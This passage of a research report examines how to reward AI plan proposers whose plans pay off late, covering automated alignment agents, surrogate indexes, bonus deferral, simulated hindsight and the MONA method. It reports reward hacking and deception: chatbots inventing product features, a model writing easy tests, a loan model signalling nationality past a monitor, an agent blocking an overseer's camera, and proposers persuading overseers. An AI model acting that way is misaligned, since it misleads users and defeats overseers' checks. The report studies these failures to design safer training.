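Trials on other data better show how useful the agents' methods are. The best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on programming, after the researchers adjusted its settings for each. Another method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on programming. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. Performance rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

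Anthropic describes the method in that last trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suspect the trial failed because of the simple way they asked the model for its preferences, and they tested only one idea.

The agents may have neglected how their methods would later perform on a large model, since their score covered two small models and nothing rewarded them for finding a method that would work on a large one. But methods that people design for small models often fail on large ones too. Testing the human methods on Claude Sonnet 4 as well would show whether the agents' methods carried over unusually badly.

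The experiment also shows how a shared score can narrow the range of proposals. When all nine agents started without a suggested direction, they quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point led to faster progress and the final score of 0.97. A narrow range matters for an open agency because the principal can choose only among the plans that proposers offer.

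In early development work, the researchers also compared the agents with an automatic search that kept or dropped ideas based only on their scores. If an idea failed because of a technical fault, the search might abandon that whole line of research, while an agent could read the records, fix the fault and try again. The researchers did not formally test this difference. A city that judged slow plans only by their early scores could likewise abandon a plan because of a fault it could have fixed.

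### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and slow results

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy". A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A task is fuzzy if its standards are hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree.

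Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgement is consistently wrong in some way. For example, someone may have to read dozens of related experiments and estimate the likelihood that an AI system is secretly working against its developers. If the experiments share a mistaken assumption, they can all support the same wrong answer, and an agent trained on people's approval would learn to make the errors that people miss.

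Whether a task is fuzzy is a separate matter from how long its results take.

| | Result known soon | Result known much later |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Whether new code passes its tests | Whether a flood barrier holds in the next great storm |
| Fuzzy | Whether an essay is well written | Whether a new line of research was worth starting |

A longer measurement window can help with the flood barrier, because the result will be clear when it arrives. Waiting longer can't settle whether the essay is good, and it may not settle the value of the research, since experts could still disagree after twenty years. A reward for quick, measurable results works against such research because its value is both slow to appear and hard to measure, and a longer window would address only the delay.

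Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy choices. An agent that tests another AI for bad behavior may report an exact failure rate, but someone has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret ambiguous ones. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people made the fuzzy choice in advance when they decided that PGR was worth improving. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make more of these choices as automation advances. Any flaw in a metric that an agent designs would then affect all the research that relies on that metric.

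Science usually recovers from poor judgement by testing ideas and revising them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research can't depend on this process, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a catastrophe caused by a system that everyone thought was safe.

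### Whether skills carry over to open-ended work

Researchers disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks will spread to open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on the two kinds of work. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both attempts.

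Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew the subject unusually well, but they had also worked on the same questions themselves, which may have made them hard to please. Still, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has produced similar evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers its latest tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

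These results show a gap, but not that it is growing. Testing for growth would require measurements of open-ended work over time. Verdicts such as "rejected" or "not useful" are too coarse for this because they don't show whether newer models are coming closer to acceptable work.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how AI models' ability to design experiments has changed over time. The benchmark gives a model one of eight open-ended research problems and asks it to design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempts by human experts, based on how much computing each needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025,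 compared with every 14 months before that.

That is strong evidence that models have improved at a kind of judgement that many people thought they lacked. The recent speed-up is less certain, because it disappears when Sherburn looks at final scores instead of efficiency. The benchmark also supplies the problem and a score, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which problem is worth solving. A proposer must make that kind of decision when it chooses between clinics and pipes.

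Some people expect skills to carry over, so that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks also improves fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. Models already write well, for example, even though writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. Models' writing skill may therefore owe little to training on math or code, and developers have no comparable way to train models on tasks where human judgement is unreliable.

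Bowkis and colleagues also consider training on a related task that is easier to check. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would become better at designing new ones. This might work, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent would learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developers would also need a way to recognize a good new test to tell whether the training had worked.

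Anthropic suggests that agents might not need much judgement if they can try enough ideas. That is plausible when an experiment takes two hours, but not when it takes twenty years. Anthropic also suggests using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzy work. This would help with plans whose results take decades only if the methods also worked on such plans, and the one trial on a commercial model was not encouraging.

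Even if skills carry over, a proposer rewarded on first-year clinic data would still earn a higher reward by submitting the reminders. Better skills could strengthen the pull toward quick, easily measured results, because a more capable proposer may be better at predicting which plans will score well.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies trained AI proposers on the real outcomes of their plans, with a short measurement window for some and a long one for others, and then compared the plans they chose. Pan and colleagues changed the code that agents started from, but did not train the agents or let them choose their tasks. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment chose their own ideas, but all of them worked toward the same score and received it within hours. The AI systems that drifted toward easier benchmarks received no reward for their results.

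Coding agents come closest to the case this report examines, because developers often train them on whether their code passes its tests. But SWE-Maintain has no comparison group of agents trained on how well their code held up after several more changes, so it can't show whether the agents broke earlier features because of what their training rewarded or because any agent that can't see the old tests would find this hard to avoid.

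## Ways to reward plans whose results arrive late

If a city wants its proposers to suggest lead pipe replacement as readily as appointment reminders, it can defer part of the reward until the results arrive, or it can base the reward on a forecast. The forecast can come from early measurements, a simulation or someone who reads the plan before anyone carries it out.

### Deferral and clawback

Deferral means holding back part of a reward until later results come in, and clawback means taking back a reward already given. The simplest schedule would give plan B's proposer 2 units each year, as the pipes deliver them. After one year, it would have 2 units, compared with 10 for proposing the reminders.

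The city could remove that gap with an advance. It expects the pipes to deliver 40 units of benefit, so it gives a reward of 10 when the work is finished and nothing more until the measured benefit passes 10. At a review in year five, it takes back any part of the advance that exceeds the benefit measured so far.

| End of year | Total reward if the pipes last | Total reward if they fail after year three |
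|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 20 | 40 | 6 |

The total reward ends up equal to the measured benefit either way. But the advance depends on a forecast, so a proposer that makes a useless plan look like plan B also gets 10 units and keeps them until the review.

The studies of vesting suggest that delaying executives' pay protects investment for a while, but that the pressure for quick results returns when executives can sell their shares. Fixed reviews in years 5, 10 and 20 could similarly favor plans whose results look best in those years.

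British regulators set how long senior bankers must wait for their bonuses. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the wait for the full bonus from eight years to four for the most senior bankers. The eight years consisted of seven years of deferral and up to a year in which bankers had to keep the shares they received (PRA, 2025). Payments can now begin in year one instead of year three. Banks must hold back 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. They therefore hold back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, down from £600,000 under the old rules.

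The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) justifies the four years partly with an internal analysis of how long banks take to discover that a decision has gone wrong. About 70 percent of bad outcomes came to light within four years, but less than half within three. The regulators also wanted to make British banks more competitive. For problems that emerge later, they rely on other tools. For example, they expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and banks can cut unpaid bonuses from other years.

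The 70 percent figure may be too high if the analysis included recent decisions whose bad results nobody has discovered yet. It also doesn't show whether deferral makes bankers more careful. Four years would be too short for plan B, which would have delivered only 8 of its 40 units by then.

The British rules also penalize late harm better than they reward late benefits. A banker whose loan turns out unusually well in year fifteen gets nothing extra. The partial exception is that at least half of a bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, whose price can rise early if investors expect good results.

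A banker may act more carefully today because of money due in four years, but training changes an AI proposer only when its developer uses a reward to update it, so holding back the reward postpones the change. A clawback is a later update that makes similar plans less likely, and it has no effect if the developer has already retired the model. A proposer that reasons about its score might respond to the promise of a later reward, but only if it cared about scores that arrive after its training ends.

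Suppose again that a model has an 80 percent chance each year of remaining in training. Plan B's expected reward is about 9.9 without the advance, just below the 10 for reminders, and about 13.2 with it. But a useless plan with an equally convincing forecast would have an expected reward of 5.9, because the model has only a 41 percent chance of still being in training at the year-five review. If the city doubled the advance to 20, the useless plan's expected reward would be 11.8, more than the reward for reminders.

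The city could instead defer payment to the company that supplies the proposer, since the company will probably outlast any one model. The company would then have a reason to train proposers that suggest good long-term plans, but it would still need a way to recognize those plans during training, years before the results arrive.

### Predicting late results from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later result, like the blood cell counts that regulators accept in trials of leukemia drugs. A single early measurement often misses part of what matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction of the later result.

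Their method uses two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that has early measurements but no late results yet. The second consists of older records that include both, and it doesn't have to show who received the treatment. Researchers use the older records to estimate

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late result, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand, such as age. E means the average, so the index is the average late result among people with the same early measurements and background. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If they assigned the treatment at random, the estimated late effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

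In the simplest case, this means multiplying the plan's effect on each early measurement by a weight and adding the results. Suppose records from other cities link each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of homes with safe tap water to 6 units of later benefit, and each one-point fall in average blood lead to 10 units. In its first year, plan B raises the share of safe homes by 30 points and lowers blood lead by 2 points. Its index is 3 × 6 + 2 × 10 = 38, close to its true value of 40, and the city has this estimate nineteen years early.

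The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the plan affects the late result only through the early measurements. If researchers already know those measurements and a person's background, knowing whether the person received the plan should not help them predict the late result. The method also assumes that treated and untreated people were comparable at the start, and that the relationship between early measurements and late results in the older records still holds in the new setting.

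Surrogacy can fail even when the early measurements capture the plan's whole effect. For example, people with more free time may use an online service more this week and also be more likely to use it next year. Older records would then exaggerate how much a rise in use this week increases use next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such hidden causes can make estimates of the long-term effect too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative method for data with hidden causes.

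### A test with nine years of job records

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a job-training program for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside County, an experiment assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over those nine years.

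Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to later results, ignoring who had received training there. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the early effect on employment would last.

| Quarters of data used | Early effect on employment | Prediction from the index |
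|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index gave an estimate very close to the true 6.4 points, while the simpler method gave almost twice that. The Riverside program encouraged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early effect that later faded. For earnings, the index used six quarters of data to predict a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

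A city would have to decide how long to wait without knowing how long is enough. If Athey and colleagues had stopped after three quarters, they would have underestimated the effect by about a third. Their late result was also an average over all nine years, so it included the early quarters they used to predict it. Predicting children's later health from lead in tap water is harder, because the early and late results measure different things.

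Because the late results were available, the researchers could also check their assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that the program affected employment except through the early measurements. But the other counties differed from Riverside even after adjustment, so the assumption that the older records still applied seemed to fail, though the prediction came out well anyway. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points.

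Early measures worked here but failed in the federal job-training program, where officials mostly just counted trainees with jobs. Athey and colleagues instead compared people who could receive training with similar people who couldn't, then weighted each early difference based on later results.

Companies have tested surrogates on many more decisions, although over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used experiments at Netflix, each comparing two versions of the service. The index agreed with the result after two months about 95 percent of the time, but agreement was easier because most of the changes had no significant effect either way. Of the changes that were positive on the index, 79 percent were also significantly positive after two months. The index missed 35 percent of all the changes that were significantly positive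 by then.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) examines how to choose which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. Decisions based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice, but after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months.

### When a better early result means a worse late one

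A plan can improve every early measurement and still do harm. Suppose a city plans to treat its water with a chemical that has the same first-year effects as plan B, so the new plan's index is also 38. If the chemical slowly corrodes the pipes and causes 50 units of damage after year ten, the plan's true value is −12. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Real reversals seem to be uncommon in online services. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop where most of the 26 experts, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, did not consider reversals a common problem. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. But there is little systematic evidence, because platforms usually stop experiments whose early results look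 bad and reserve long ones for important changes.

Known reversals often involve content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the signals that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from ranking highly. After one month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A reward based on the first few weeks would have favored the wrong choice in both cases.

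Rewarding a surrogate can also make it stop working. Suppose the index is accurate for 19 kinds of plan out of 20 and far too high for the other. A researcher who picks a plan at random will usually get a good estimate. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, so a proposer rewarded on the index would learn to suggest the one kind the index overrates.

Sigerson and colleagues give an example from the workshop. A platform might find that people who are active seven days after a change are also active after sixty days. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise, but people may not have formed any lasting habit. Similarly, a city plan could have residents run their taps for several minutes before each water test, which would lower the measured lead without making the water any safer during the rest of the day.

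Adding measurements makes this harder. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a misleading advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. An index that also includes the time people spend on the seller's website is less likely to overrate the advertisement. Similarly, a measure of corrosion could reveal the problem with the water treatment, but only if someone thought to include it.

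Each new measurement also needs a reliable weight. To learn the weights from experiments alone, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as measurements, and few platforms have enough. The workshop participants also found that indexes usually work well only for the kind of change they were built from, so a city couldn't safely use an index from water projects to judge a school program. The participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even if a platform runs only a few to check its surrogates, but such a check would take twenty years for plan B.

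### Simulated hindsight

Even early measurements can take a year to collect. In their shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by training chatbots on consequences simulated by a language model.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice about products, restaurants and courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The chatbot could see a table of features and prices for three options, while the customer had to ask about them and then choose one or none. For ordinary training, the simulated customer compared two conversations and picked the one it preferred. For training with "hindsight", the customer first learned how the choice had turned out, such as whether the television it bought really had an 8K screen. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons in each of the three settings.

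When the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the value customers received fell. In the main shopping experiment, that value ended below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the chatbots trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and value both rose. Real people who used the chatbots had similar results.

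Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. Neither trained version of Llama-3-8B was trained on a set of tests that measure how often a model makes things up, where higher scores are better. The original model averaged 0.44 on these tests. Training on immediate ratings lowered the average to 0.43, while training with hindsight raised it to 0.50.

Simulated hindsight keeps the chatbot's sales pitch out of the forecast. A customer who has just heard from a chatbot that a television is excellent will expect to enjoy it. The simulation can leave out that conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

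This argument is weaker for an AI that proposes plans. A simulator's errors depend on which plan is proposed, whether or not they also depend on the wording. If the simulator overestimates the benefit of appointment reminders fivefold, reminders with a true benefit of 10 would score 50 and beat the pipes, which score 40. Training would then favor reminders even if no proposer exaggerated.

The shopping task was also unusually easy to simulate. The simulator only had to check a table to see whether a product met a requirement. Participants in the human test learned what their choice would have given them, but they didn't live with the product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need to change for processes with many stages. To score plan B, a simulator would have to forecast twenty years of wear on the pipes, population changes and children's health, and nobody could fully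 check the forecast until the twenty years had passed.

### Judging the plan in advance

People often trust a plan because they understand it, even when they haven't seen the results of similar plans. Ought, a research organization, gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope in 2022. Engineers couldn't test thousands of telescopes first, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

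Ought argued for training AI systems in a similar way, by judging the steps of their reasoning instead of their final results. It called this "supervising process." The approach needs no data on late results, which are expensive or impossible to collect for tasks such as planning policy over decades. It also gives an AI less reason to manipulate the measurement of results, since its reward doesn't depend on them.

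Ought illustrated the choice with an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on the profits that followed from its decisions, or on the judgement of a supervisor who uses AI tools to evaluate each decision beforehand. They could also combine the two by having people narrow the options to several that look equally good and letting a model predict which will do best in the long run.

The main difficulty is that developers can almost always improve a metric by training the whole system on it. Ought conceded that systems trained this way had replaced more carefully structured ones in image recognition and language processing. A reader of Ought's essay objected that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to train it on results. A city would feel this pressure if a neighboring city's proposers were producing better clinic figures.

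Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step for everything that follows, so a step can earn a high reward by setting up a later one. MONA trains each step only on

reward = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The AI can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose value the overseer can see in advance.

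In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning a reward first for correct tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. An AI proposer could similarly write an easily beaten baseline into its plan and later earn a reward for beating it.

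In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 percent of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh teacher and with concern for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

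A third experiment used a grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the MONA agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task well. In some cases it could still do so without blocking the camera, so the forecasts did not have to be perfect.

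These were small tests, with two steps in each language-model task. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that MONA can stop an AI from using one step to set up an undeserved reward in another. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still catch most bad behavior by monitoring, and MONA can make a system less capable. As an example of lost capability, they cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a mistake. With MONA, an overseer would probably have given the move a low score, and the program would have learned not to play it.

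### Persuasion and the disagreement about hindsight

For an AI that proposes plans, persuasion is the larger problem. Writing a proposal is a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent an AI from earning undeserved rewards in one step. Farquhar and colleagues state that the AI still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. A proposer trained this way has no reason to manipulate the clinic records, but it has a strong incentive to make its plan sound good. Since AI systems can out-persuade expert humans, this training has the same weakness as rewarding a proposer whenever the principal picks its plan.

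The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate, though. The pipes are worth four times as much as the reminders, so an overseer could underestimate the pipes by 70 percent and still rank them first, at 12 units to the reminders' 10. A one-year score underestimates the pipes by 95 percent. So judging plans in advance is an improvement as long as proposers can't shift forecasts by more than the real differences between plans. It helps less when two plans are close in value and one has a much better argument.

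The city can limit the AI's ability to persuade the overseer by having the overseer judge a plain summary written by someone else. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an AI explain its action before approval makes one-step manipulation more likely. But without the explanation, an overseer may reject a good plan whose benefits are hard to see. The city could also get the forecast from a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. In the loan experiment, however, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bet on it without telling anyone that the model was cheating.

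Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see simulated consequences because forecasts are easy to influence. Farquhar and colleagues disagree here too, because they worry that an AI will learn to exploit whatever produces those consequences. They tested this by having a separate, unchanging copy of the model finish each loan decision and basing approval on the result. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone, and the copy picked it up.

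Both can be right because the shopping and loan experiments involved different kinds of influence. The shopping chatbot misled a person, and simulating the outcome exposed the lie. The loan model influenced another AI that completed the task, and was rewarded for the outcome this produced. An open agency has both problems, since people choose the plans and other AI systems may carry them out. A simulation would help catch exaggerated promises, but if it used the same AI systems to carry out the plan, a proposer could be rewarded for hiding instructions to them in the plan's text.

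### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies differ in how soon they can reward plan B, what kind of forecast they need and how a proposer could exploit them.

| Remedy | Wait for a reward | Forecast it depends on | Easiest way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Up to 20 years | None, unless there is an advance | Make results look good at review dates |
| Surrogate outcomes | About a year | The link between early and late results | Improve the early measurements alone |
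| Simulated hindsight | Time to run the simulation | The simulator's model of the world | Suggest plans that the simulator overrates |
| Judging in advance | Time to read and check the plan | The overseer's judgement | Write persuasive proposals |

The sooner a reward is given, the more it depends on a forecast of the plan's results. Deferring the full reward until the results arrive requires no forecast, but it is nearly useless for training a model that its developer will soon replace. The other three methods can reward a plan while the model is still in training, but they can all give high rewards to plans that never work.

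The best choice depends on what the city can observe early. For pipes, lead levels in water and blood are sensible surrogates, and the city can test them without notice so that nobody can prepare. For a flood barrier, engineers need to judge the design, perhaps with a simulation of water levels checked against past floods. For the slightly cleaner air of plan C, the city can measure pollution directly and estimate the benefit from existing health research.

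The late results are still useful after the proposer has gone. If the pipes deliver 15 units instead of 40, the city can lower the weights in its surrogate index, correct its simulator or trust the overseer's forecasts less. It can start making these corrections after a few years instead of waiting the full twenty. But if proposers have manipulated the records, the corrections will teach the forecasters to favor manipulated plans, so the late results also need to be measured independently.
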